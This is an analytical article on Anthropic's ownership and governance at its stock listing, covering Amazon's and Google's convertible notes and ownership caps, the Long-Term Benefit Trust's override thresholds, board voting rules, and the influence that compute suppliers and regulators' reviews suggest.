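Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes. The notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Clubic. Infobae gives the same two prices for Google's notes. A $1 billion note would convert into about 478 million shares at $2.09, worth $39.7 billion at the listing price, or about 198 million shares at $5.05, worth $16.4 billion.

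The lower price also supports the idea that the cheap shares in Series H came from old notes. Those shares were priced at $20.93, or $2.09 after adjusting for Anthropic's later ten-for-one stock split.

Amazon had exchanged some of its notes for non-voting preferred stock by early 2026, according to Nolan, and it converted more at the listing. It received 1.92 billion shares and would own 3.48 billion after converting everything, so its remaining notes could convert into about 1.56 billion more.

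As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of what it owed on these notes. Accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, even though it paid no cash. By the end of June 2026, these charges totaled $113.2 billion, most of Anthropic's $132.9 billion accumulated deficit, according to thezvi. Mowshowitz suggests treating the notes as if their holders had already converted them.

His approach is sensible for estimating who will eventually benefit from Anthropic's growth, but it overstates the stock Amazon owned at the listing. If Amazon converted the rest, Anthropic would have about 14.6 billion shares instead of 13.1 billion, on the amendment's projections. Everyone else's economic stake would shrink by about 11%, so an investor with 1% of the company would end up with 0.89%. Other investors' votes would stay the same, because Amazon's new shares would also be Class N.

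### How Amazon can own 14.7% under a 12% cap

Amazon is keeping some of its notes because it "has elected not to waive" its ownership cap, according to Anthropic's amended prospectus, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. But Infobae puts the cap at 12%, and Amazon was going to own 14.7% of the stock.

The most likely explanation is that the cap uses a larger count of shares than the 14.7% figure does. If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, its 1.92 billion shares should be 12% of the relevant total, which makes that total 16 billion. Anthropic expected to have only about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the offering. But employee options and unearned stock awards would add about 2.8 billion, and the result depends on what the contract counts:

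| Shares counted | Total | Amazon's 1.92bn shares |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering | 13.1bn | 14.7% |
| The same, plus employee options and unearned awards | 15.9bn | 12.1% |
| The same, plus Amazon's unconverted notes | 17.5bn | 11.0% |
| The same, plus shares reserved for future grants | 19.5bn | 9.8% |

The second row comes very close to 12%, and rounding in the published figures could account for the difference. This explanation is plausible because companies often negotiate investment contracts on a diluted share count of this kind. It isn't proven, though, because there are several ways to count a company's shares, and one of them might come close to 12% by chance.

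The cap might instead cover only some of Amazon's shares. Clubic, citing Bloomberg, describes it as a limit on note conversions. Twelve percent of the outstanding stock would be about 1.57 billion shares, so Amazon would need another 350 million from purchases that the cap did not cover. Its $5 billion investment in April 2026 might supply part of that. At the $350 billion valuation in Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), the price would be very roughly $23 a share after the later split, and Amazon would have received about 220 million shares if it took stock instead of another note. It would still be 130 million short, so the diluted count is the simpler explanation.

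#### Why the count matters for Google

Google's cap of 14.99% is essentially the same as the 15% ceiling in the 2025 court documents, so Anthropic does not appear to have loosened it as Google's investment grew from about $3 billion to more than $23 billion. Google was also below the cap at the listing by any of these counts.

In its private placement contract, Google agreed to buy about 135 million Class N shares at an assumed price of $74, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If the full purchase would have taken Google over a contractual ownership threshold, Anthropic could issue fewer shares and Google would put the remaining money into a "rollover note". The cap would therefore limit how much stock Google bought without reducing the amount it invested.

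At the listing price, Google had room under the cap for about $20 billion more stock if the cap counts only outstanding shares, or about $60 billion if it also counts employee options and awards. Either figure would be lower if Google converted any notes it had kept. Infobae treats the $10 billion placement as part of the additional $30 billion that Google promised in April, which would leave up to $20 billion. Investing all of that would take Google almost exactly to the limit if only outstanding shares count.

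#### Who can lift the caps

The phrase "has elected not to waive" implies that the decision was at least partly Amazon's. If Amazon can waive the cap alone, Anthropic can't rely on the cap to limit Amazon's stake. Convertible notes often contain limits that protect the lender, because owning a large stake can bring reporting duties, different accounting treatment or closer attention from regulators. Amazon might therefore have had its own reasons to stay under 12%.

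Clubic, again citing Bloomberg, reports that Amazon promised to keep the cap. Such a promise would make the cap firmer, but how much depends on whom Amazon promised and for how long. Anthropic may also have to agree to any waiver of Amazon's cap. It is also unclear who could waive Google's.

If Amazon waived its cap and converted everything, it would own 23.8% of Anthropic and still have no vote for directors. But its share of Class N would rise from about 34% to about 48%. It could then block an unfavourable change to the class's terms with support from holders of only another 2% or so of the class, which would give it more power to protect its own investment but no new power to direct the company.

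The available evidence suggests that both caps held at the listing. The evidence is stronger for Google, because its ceiling had been on the record for 20 months and its stake was below that ceiling even on the narrowest count. Amazon's cap held if it is measured on the diluted count or applies only to conversions. But outsiders had no published figure from 2023 or 2024 to compare with the 12%, so they can't tell whether Amazon had accepted the same limit from the beginning.

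### How much the two companies stand to gain

The ban on voting and the caps did little to limit how much Google and Amazon stood to gain or lose as Anthropic's value changed. At $83 a share, the Class N stock Amazon owned at the listing was worth about $159 billion. The shares it could obtain from its remaining notes were worth another $129 billion, or about 45% of the total. That total, about $289 billion, was roughly 22 times what Amazon had invested.

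Asianet Newsable calculated that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price was worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, counting only its stock. Amazon can also convert its notes into shares at a small fraction of the market price, so the notes' value should move almost one for one with the shares. Including the notes raises the figure to about $3.5 billion.

By keeping some notes unconverted, Amazon stays under its cap and has more protection than a stockholder would if Anthropic failed, because lenders normally have a claim on a company's assets before stockholders receive anything. Amazon can still convert the notes to stock and share in the gains if Anthropic succeeds.

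Debt can also give an investor power over a struggling company, as it did at MPower, where lenders obtained the right to convert their loans into a controlling stake. Anthropic was in a much stronger position. According to thezvi, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. At the two reported conversion prices, Amazon's remaining notes represent about $3.3 billion to $7.9 billion of original lending. Repaying that amount would not have threatened Anthropic, and Amazon would have had little reason to demand repayment while it could exchange the notes for stock worth $129 billion.

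Amazon may also be able to sell its whole position without going over the cap. It could sell some Class N shares, convert notes to replace them and then sell again. Shares sold to an unaffiliated buyer would generally become Class A. If Amazon sold all 3.48 billion shares this way, they would make up nearly a third of Class A, giving other investors votes that Amazon never had.

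## The case that stockholders could have undone the Trust

Amazon and Google had no votes, but from 2023 until the listing, a large enough group of other stockholders could change or end the Trust's powers through an override vote. Critics thought this might leave the Trust with little real power. Their concern was reasonable, since the rules were looser than Anthropic had implied, especially before November 2025. But outside investors almost certainly couldn't have removed the Trust without the founders' help.

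### What the critics objected to

Anthropic disclosed the override when it announced the Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described "failsafe" provisions that stockholders could use if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed, but gave no percentages. The lawyers who designed the Trust gave none either, and Anthropic didn't publish the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets out the trustees' powers.

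The Effective Altruism Forum post that had called the Trust possibly powerless explained that without the percentages and a list of who held voting shares, outsiders couldn't tell whether an override would take near-unanimity or the agreement of a few large funds. Amazon and Google had not yet confirmed that their shares carried no votes, so it seemed possible that together they could supply much of the majority.

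Stockholders might not even have needed to hold the vote, because trustees who knew that investors could remove them might avoid doing anything investors strongly disliked. The post also argued that Anthropic had probably withheld the percentages because they looked bad, since publishing them would have been easy.

In the forum replies, one reader argued that unusual governance structures tend to work poorly in practice, and that outsiders should expect the same of Anthropic's until the company showed otherwise. Another thought some check on the trustees was reasonable, but not one that two big companies might control.

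Part of the answer was already available, because Delaware supplies copies of companies' certificates of incorporation on request. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the Trust, obtained Anthropic's and published the thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. (The software developer Simon Willison later came across the copies he had shared, as Willison (2026) describes.)

### The two routes to an override

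Stockholders could approve an override either by a high percentage of all the voting stock or by separate votes in three groups.

| Route | Whose votes counted | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single count | All voting stock together | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Group votes (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | More than half | At least half |
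| | All other voting preferred stock | More than half | At least 75% |

The thresholds changed one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", which is when the Trust became entitled to elect a majority of the board. That date was either 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. It fell in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024, the month Amazon invested another $2.75 billion. Because investors put in so much money early, the Trust became harder to remove two and a half years sooner than it would have under the fallback date.

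Stein-Perlman wrote that if Anthropic's talk of "supermajorities" referred to these rules, it was "odd and misleading". Until November 2025, the group route required only a little over half of each group, not a supermajority. Anthropic had also said that the required majorities would rise as the Trust's power phased in, but the certificate had only one increase, and it came a year after the phase-in was complete. During that year, the Trust had the right to elect most of the board, but stockholders could still remove that right under the lower thresholds.

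Stein-Perlman wondered whether Anthropic had been describing different rules, contained in the unpublished Trust Agreement. That seems unlikely, because according to Morley and colleagues, the Trust Agreement, the certificate and the other main contracts all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for major amendments. If so, the Trust Agreement didn't set percentages that were easier to meet, but outsiders had only the word of the company's own lawyers for this.

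### Why it matters that non-voting stock didn't count

Both routes left out non-voting preferred stock, including the shares Amazon and Google held. The single count also left out any votes attached to the Trust's own Class T stock, so the trustees couldn't vote against their own removal.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, and 40 of them have no vote. Under an 85% rule that counts only voting stock, an override needs 51 shares (85% of 60). If the rule counted all 100 shares, an override would need 85, which is impossible when only 60 can vote. Leaving out the non-voting shares keeps their owners from helping with an override, but makes an override easier for everyone else.

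At the listing, about 43% of Anthropic's stock was non-voting Class N. With the same mix under the old rules, 85% of the votes would have been only about 48% of the company's shares, so holders of less than half of Anthropic could have ended the Trust's powers over the objections of Amazon and Google. A group that wanted to keep the Trust could also have blocked the single count with just over 15% of the voting stock, or less than 9% of all the shares.

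### Whether outside investors had the numbers

Anthropic didn't publish a breakdown of its voting stock for 2023 to 2025. The best substitute is its prospectus, which lists holdings as of 30 September 2026. According to Financial Express, each of the seven founders held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the Class A stock before the offering. Together they held about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 25.5%.

Everyone else therefore held about 74.5%. If every investor, employee and former employee had voted to remove the Trust, they would have fallen about half a percentage point short of the old 75% threshold and more than ten points short of the 85% one.

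This calculation depends on some assumptions:

- The percentages are pro forma, meaning they show the company's stock as it would look once the old preferred shares had become Class A or Class N for the listing.
- They treat Class A as equivalent to the old voting stock. Some Series C shares had votes and others didn't, and if non-voting shares owned by financial investors later became Class A, the founders' share of the earlier vote was larger than 25.5%.
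- The founders' totals include about 2.8 million options and stock units each, which couldn't vote yet. Leaving them out lowers the founders' share by about 0.3 points, and the others then fall only 0.2 points short of 75%.

The published percentages are rounded, so a gap of 0.2 points is too small to rely on. But the 75% threshold had expired by then, and the founders probably had a bigger share while it applied. In Series H alone, investors other than the large cloud companies bought about 850 million shares, paying $50 billion at a split-adjusted $58.90 a share. If those all became Class A, the founders held about 29% of the voting stock just before that round. They probably held even more in 2024 and 2025, unless they had given away or sold many shares since.

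Raising the threshold also made the Trust less dependent on the founders voting together. Based on the 2026 figures, it would have taken all seven founders to block an override at 75%, but any five could have blocked one at 85%.

If all seven founders wanted to remove the Trust, they would have needed votes from about two-thirds of the other voting stock under the old threshold, and about four-fifths under the new one. Either threshold is hard to meet, but investors and founders could meet it if they agreed.

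#### The group route

The group route depended even more directly on the founders. The certificate defines "Founders" by reference to a separate voting agreement, but the term presumably means the seven co-founders. Their holdings are almost equal, so four of them could supply the majority needed before November 2025, and six were needed afterwards. Outside investors could not replace those votes, however much they invested.

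Series A investors also had a veto, although their round supplied less than 0.1% of the money Anthropic had raised by June 2026. Investors who had paid about $62 million for slightly more than half of the Series A stock could block an override by this route. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the main Series A investors, were also prominent funders of AI safety work, so they were unlikely to agree to an override lightly. A hostile investor could, however, have tried to buy their shares.

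The third group, the other voting preferred stock, was small at first. In 2023 it consisted of the voting shares in Series B and Series C, which did not include Sam Bankman-Fried's large Series B holding. A few venture funds could perhaps have formed a majority. By 2026 the group included many more investors from much larger rounds, and its approval required a 75% vote.

Employees' common stock didn't count in any of the three groups, so if the founders and the preferred investors agreed, they could have overridden the Trust even if every other employee objected. Such an agreement was the easiest realistic way to remove the Trust, especially before November 2025.

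#### Issuing more voting shares

Stein-Perlman also worried that Anthropic could create or transfer voting power to change the result. The certificate required the company to give the Trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with 50% or more of the total vote. He would have preferred a threshold closer to 2%, though he said he couldn't judge how much of a burden that would be for the company.

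The 50% trigger leaves a gap, but using it to dilute the founders was never a serious prospect. To reduce them from 25.5% of the voting stock to 15%, Anthropic would have had to issue about 4.7 billion new voting shares, or 41% of the enlarged total. One buyer could have taken all of them without setting off the notice rule, but at the Series H price they would have cost about $275 billion, nearly twice what the company had raised in its history. The board would have had to approve the sale, and every other stockholder would then have had to vote for the override.

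### The board's vote, and a possible way around it

Stockholders' votes were not enough to change the certificate. Stein-Perlman found that an amendment to the Trust's rights also needed approval from at least 75% of the board. How much this protected the Trust depended on how many directors it had elected:

| Period | Sitting directors | Votes needed | Fewest Trust-elected directors who had to agree |
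|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to May 2025 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| From May 2025, when Reed Hastings joined | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| From April 2026 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The table counts only sitting directors. If the rule also counted empty seats, approval in the first row would require four votes out of five, including one from Jay Kreps, the only director the Trust had elected by then.

On the simpler reading, the Trust was most vulnerable to an override in the year before Hastings joined. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital could have approved the change for the board without Kreps. Two more founders, together with narrow majorities of the Series A and other voting preferred stock, could have completed the override. By April 2026, at least three of the Trust's four directors would have had to support the change, and the trustees could replace those directors if they learned of the plan in time.

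It isn't certain who the Trust's four directors were. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a paper by a professor and a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, counts Daniela Amodei among them and treats Chris Liddell as a choice of the common stockholders. The more natural assumption is that Liddell was the fourth. Either way, an override supported by both Amodeis and Razavi would have needed three of the other four directors. But if Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust's majority depended on a founder, which makes it a weaker check on management.

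Stockholders may also have been able to get around the board's vote. As the designers describe it, stockholders could amend the Trust Agreement without the trustees' consent, and Fried and Reiter presume that this would let stockholders dismiss the trustees. New trustees could then remove the Trust's directors and elect others who would approve a change to the certificate. Outsiders couldn't rule this out, because the Trust Agreement was still not public in May 2026. Stockholders would first have needed the same high percentages, so the founders could still have blocked the plan.

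Stein-Perlman also worried that the Trust Agreement gave stockholders a second way to overpower the trustees, because it allowed some long-standing stockholders to "enforce" the Trust. Someone he consulted told him that this was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the Trust's rules. He welcomed the explanation but hadn't verified it. He also noted that he had no legal training and couldn't reconcile the override with a clause that seemed to forbid any weakening of the Trust while its Class T stock existed.

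After trying to work out who held the shares, he tentatively concluded that the thresholds were "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least let an outsider he trusted read it and report any serious problems.

#### Investors' other check on the board

Investors could also restrain the Trust's directors without removing the Trust. Under a clause added to the certificate between 2023 and 2025, certain decisions could require approval from either the director chosen by preferred investors or at least 61% of the sitting directors. Those decisions were listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, another unpublished contract.

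The Trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they would have needed Razavi or another director to join them to approve anything on that list. Fried and Reiter note that the list could in theory have covered every major decision, in which case the Trust's directors could have blocked proposals but not passed their own. If it included dismissing the chief executive, controlling the board would have given the trustees much less power in a crisis.

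### The designers' defence of the override

Anthropic presented the Trust as an experiment. The Trust had to be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but the company thought it unlikely that anyone would get such a new design right the first time. Anthropic expected to make most changes by agreement with the trustees, and kept the override for cases where they refused. The thresholds for using the override would rise because, by then, the company would have more experience and AI would be more dangerous.

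There were good reasons for some kind of override. Without one, if the trustees became incompetent or began to use their position for an unrelated cause, others would have had to go to court to correct the problem. The trustees and directors could change the rules together at first, but the designers allowed this only until the trustees could elect most of the board. Otherwise the trustees could have chosen directors who would help them enlarge their own powers.

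The override wasn't limited to misconduct, which weakens this defence. Stockholders could have used it against trustees for doing what the Trust was meant to do, such as replacing directors who wanted to rush out a dangerous model. Only the difficulty of assembling the votes would have protected the trustees.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI

Critics of the Trust worried that stockholders could remove it too easily. Fried and Reiter argue nearly the opposite, that investors need a way to remove people like the trustees. They call the stockholders' override a "kill switch" and compare Anthropic with the only two other companies they could find in which self-appointed guardians of a social mission could overrule profit-seeking investors, neither of which had such a switch.

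The first is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by American state pension funds followed. Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law*, a Fortune article about the paper, that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The directors' decision harmed investors, and in 2022 it led Unilever to give the Israeli partner a permanent right to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

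The second is OpenAI, whose non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, most of the directors who had fired him left, and several prominent safety researchers later left too. Fried and Reiter argue that these directors also put investors at risk and set back their own cause.

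During the crisis at OpenAI, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to keep trustees from making decisions that most stockholders would find unreasonable, because trustees don't want to lose their positions. They also doubt that investors would use it if humanity really were in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government action. But they accept that trustees who worry about dismissal may do too little for the mission.

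Their account of the incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. They compare only three companies, and the Ben & Jerry's arrangement had lasted two decades before it failed. Anthropic's record could add little evidence, because their paper is dated 3 May 2026, less than three weeks after the Trust gained its majority. OpenAI's crisis also suggests that whether investors have a formal override may not determine the outcome. Its investors had no legal power to remove the directors, yet pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and employees reversed the directors' decision in five days.

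Fried and Reiter also describe the required supermajority as unspecified, though the certificates that Stein-Perlman published gave the percentages. They estimate that each founder held slightly less than 2% of Anthropic's equity, and say that the founders might be able to block an override, depending on the threshold. Seven such holdings come to about 13% of all the stock, which is too little to block an 85% vote, but the certificate counted only voting stock, and the founders' share of that was roughly twice as large. On these figures, Wall Street would have needed several founders to agree before it could override the Trust, although Fortune's headline described Anthropic's safety mission as one that "Wall Street can veto".

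### Whether anyone attempted an override

There is no public record of an attempt to override the Trust before the listing. In June 2026, Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet been tested. The Trust also kept adding directors until they made up a majority of the board, so stockholders had not voted away its right to choose them.

An attempt that failed, or a threat that never reached a vote, would be much harder to detect. Anthropic was a private company with no general duty to announce them, and Stein-Perlman had asked it in 2024 to promise to disclose major changes to the Trust promptly. Investors could have influenced the trustees with a private warning that left no public trace. But the trustees could work out whether the investors had enough votes, and a warning from investors without the founders' support would not have worried them much.

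## The case that suppliers have influence without votes

Amazon and Google couldn't vote to remove the Trust, but they might still influence Anthropic's decisions through the computing power they rent to it, the further conditional funding they have promised, and their sales of Claude.

This argument often treats dependence, influence and control as the same thing. Anthropic depends on a supplier if losing it would seriously harm Anthropic. The supplier has influence if it can change Anthropic's decisions, and control if it can make those decisions itself. A hospital depends on its electricity company, for example, but the electricity company has no say in which patients the hospital treats. Anthropic's prospectus leaves little doubt that it depends on Amazon and Google, but there is much less evidence that they have influenced its decisions.

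### Computing capacity

Anthropic's largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run its models. By 2 November 2026 it had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed dollar amount, according to National Law Review. Reuters reports that its non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments were only $54.6 billion at the end of 2025.

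These are some of the largest deals:

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Apr 2026 to Jul 2033 | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to Apr 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon; it must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Nov 2026 to Jun 2033 | After a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
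| Broadcom | About $161.2bn of leases | – | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Largely on 90 days' notice |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86bn | To 2033 and 2034 | – |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for the three big cloud providers. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the terms for the chipmaker Broadcom, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the sum for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The 90-day exit is from CNA's account of an earlier, smaller version of the SpaceXAI deal. The last row is from a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

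Anthropic's cloud commitments were still growing as it prepared to go public. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, the minimum commitments were $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Five weeks later, the combined minimum for all three cloud providers was nearly $24 billion higher.

A customer usually puts pressure on a supplier by threatening to take its business elsewhere, but Anthropic can't do that with the money it has already committed. If it bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion and get no services for it. Anthropic can still send any extra business to someone else, and it has kept signing new deals, but its minimum spending commitments protect Google and Amazon from losing most of the business they already have from it.

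Anthropic also needs more compute than these contracts provide. It said in the draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needed, according to *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. To fill the gap, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which it said cost "significantly more" than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts.

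Anthropic didn't publish the difference in price, but its operating loss that quarter was $567 million. If the short-term compute cost at least 13% more than the long-term rate, the extra cost alone accounts for the loss. (The quarter also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.)

A supplier's refusal to sell is the nearest thing in the prospectus to an investor using its position against Anthropic. But chips were scarce everywhere. Anthropic said TSMC, which makes them, had at times been unable to meet demand, and Microsoft told its own investors that some capacity it rents was arriving late. Google and Amazon also need chips for their own models. If they keep those chips for themselves, they hurt Anthropic, but they aren't necessarily trying to change what Anthropic does.

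#### A year of payments to Google

Google's minimum comes to about $16.5 billion a year if Anthropic spreads it evenly over the contract. How heavy that is depends on which revenue figure it is set against:

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Google's yearly minimum as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6bn | About 360% |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35bn | 47% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8bn | 24% |

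The last row is the best guide to what Anthropic could afford at the listing. At that pace, Google's minimum takes about 24 cents of each dollar of revenue. If revenue fell by half, the minimum would take 49 cents. The early payments are probably smaller than the average, because Google has to build the capacity before charging for it.

The first row shows that the contract was a big gamble. Anthropic signed it in March 2026, when its latest full-year revenue was $4.6 billion. Early that year, Dario Amodei had said on a podcast that a company buying compute years ahead could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

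Suppliers would have the most power over Anthropic if it made that mistake, because it would have to ask them to lower or delay its payments. They could ask for something in return, such as exclusive rights to sell a model or seats on the board. Anthropic was far from this position when it listed. It owed $69.8 billion on all its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it received any money from the IPO.

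### Money promised on conditions

Google and Amazon promised Anthropic further money in April 2026, on conditions described in the exhibits to its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's $20 billion depends on computing capacity. Amazon's money comes in instalments of $5 billion, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic blacked out the actual targets, as American securities rules allow for information that a company treats as confidential and not material.

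By the October filing, Amazon's conditional amount had fallen to $15 billion and Google's to $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The simplest explanation is that Amazon had paid one instalment and Google had paid $10 billion. This would also explain why Amazon's total investment is about $18 billion in Hindustan Times but $13 billion in NDTV Profit. Google then bought $10 billion of stock in the private placement, which counted against its promise and left about $10 billion, half the amount that Infobae's account implied.

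If Anthropic misses a target, it may not receive the instalment tied to it. No published account describes a further penalty, such as having to repay money already invested. Amazon may also have some control over whether Anthropic reaches its targets. If the targets count chips that Amazon installs, a delay at Amazon's data centres could delay Amazon's investment.

Broadcom's terms are the clearest example of what a missed target can cost. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with convertible notes. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate on new notes rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune article.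 After a year, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion at the normal rate and $1.14 billion at the higher one. Broadcom could convert the larger sum into stock worth about $1.34 billion at the discounted price. Other stockholders would bear the cost of the discount through dilution.

Conditions like these could affect a safety decision even if nobody at Google or Broadcom mentioned safety. Suppose Anthropic's staff want to delay a new model by three months for more testing. Anthropic would lose the sales it would have made in that time. If it missed a revenue target as a result, it could also lose an instalment from Google and pay more for Broadcom's credit. The directors would then have a stronger financial reason to release the model on time, and the Trust could not change the contract terms by replacing the directors.

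Because the targets are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a three-month delay would come close to missing one. The money has also become less important. After the placement, Amazon and Google still had about $25 billion to give, but Anthropic could have done without it. Its cash in September plus the proceeds of the listing came to about $237 billion, before fees and later spending. Anthropic said that raising money through an IPO could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

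### Sales through the investors' clouds

Businesses can buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, sales through all three companies made up 48% of revenue.

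The cloud providers also collect much of the money customers owe Anthropic. At the end of 2025, they were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million outstanding, up from a 42% share a year earlier. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned that this information could affect how much compute they supply and how hard they try to sell Claude.

The cloud providers' fees seem to have risen sharply. In 2025, the providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of sales made through them. In the first half of 2026, those sales were about $7.8 billion, and Anthropic's fees to "channel partners" rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of the increase went to the cloud providers, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar.

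These figures are consistent with a supplier using its strong position to raise prices. But channel partners include companies other than the cloud providers, and Anthropic may have agreed to higher fees in return for more promotion or capacity. Even if the cloud providers did force the increase, that would show that they could charge Anthropic more, not that they could influence how it develops AI.

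Anthropic has some protection here because it sets its own prices and has a direct contract with each customer, even when the sale goes through a cloud marketplace. If Amazon stopped promoting Claude, customers could still buy it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. Some would not bother, especially large companies that would need to approve a new supplier first.

### How regulators tested the claim

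British merger law uses a similar idea of influence. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. This requires much less than a majority of the votes. The CMA looks at shares, board seats and other arrangements, including financial ones. Its guidance gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw its loans unless a company followed a particular policy.

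In 2024 the CMA examined both of Anthropic's big investors and reached the same result for different reasons. It closed the Amazon case in September because the deal was too small for it to review. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply was below the 25% that would have given the CMA another basis for review. The CMA therefore never had to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

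In November the CMA concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It considered Google's non-voting stake and loans, its supply of computing power and its distribution of Claude. This decision, which favours Anthropic, is the only one by a regulator that directly addresses whether one of the company's suppliers has influence over it.

In March 2025, the CMA reached the opposite view about a similar partnership, concluding that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 despite having no vote on OpenAI's board. It declined to investigate further because it found that this influence had not grown into control. In the CMA's view, a cloud company that funds an AI developer can influence it without a vote, and each partnership must be examined separately.

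Both Anthropic decisions came before most of the commitments in the prospectus. The reason for closing the Amazon case would probably not apply to a similar deal today, because the UK's turnover limit, though since raised to £100 million, is only about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The finding on Google is more useful, but at that point Google had invested about a tenth of what it had invested by the end of 2026.

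The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked at the contracts themselves. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. They found that the cloud companies had received, to varying degrees:

- large equity stakes and, in some cases, a share of the AI developer's revenue
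- rights to consultation, some rights of control, and some exclusive rights
- promises that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud
- access to sensitive technical and business information

The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for an AI developer to change suppliers. A right to be consulted also lets an investor influence decisions without a vote, because the investor learns of a plan early enough to object. But the staff withheld many details as confidential and often described the three partnerships together, so the study doesn't establish how strong Amazon's or Google's rights over Anthropic were. It also did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

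The US Justice Department went further after winning an antitrust case against Google over internet search. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, saying that banning Google from holding such stakes could have unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. The court's ruling that September left Google free to keep its stake in Anthropic.

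The department worried that Google might extend its power in search to AI. It never had to prove that Google influenced Anthropic's decisions, so the outcome is little evidence of whether Google did. Anthropic's objection suggests that in early 2025 it feared losing Google's money more than it feared Google's influence, though a company that depended on an investor would probably defend that investor anyway.

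### Why the suppliers may have less power than they seem to

Anthropic can buy from several competing companies. Google, its largest cloud supplier, accounts for about 14% of the $895.4 billion, and Amazon for about 12%. If either raised its prices, Anthropic could give its next contract to another supplier, such as SpaceXAI or a smaller cloud provider.

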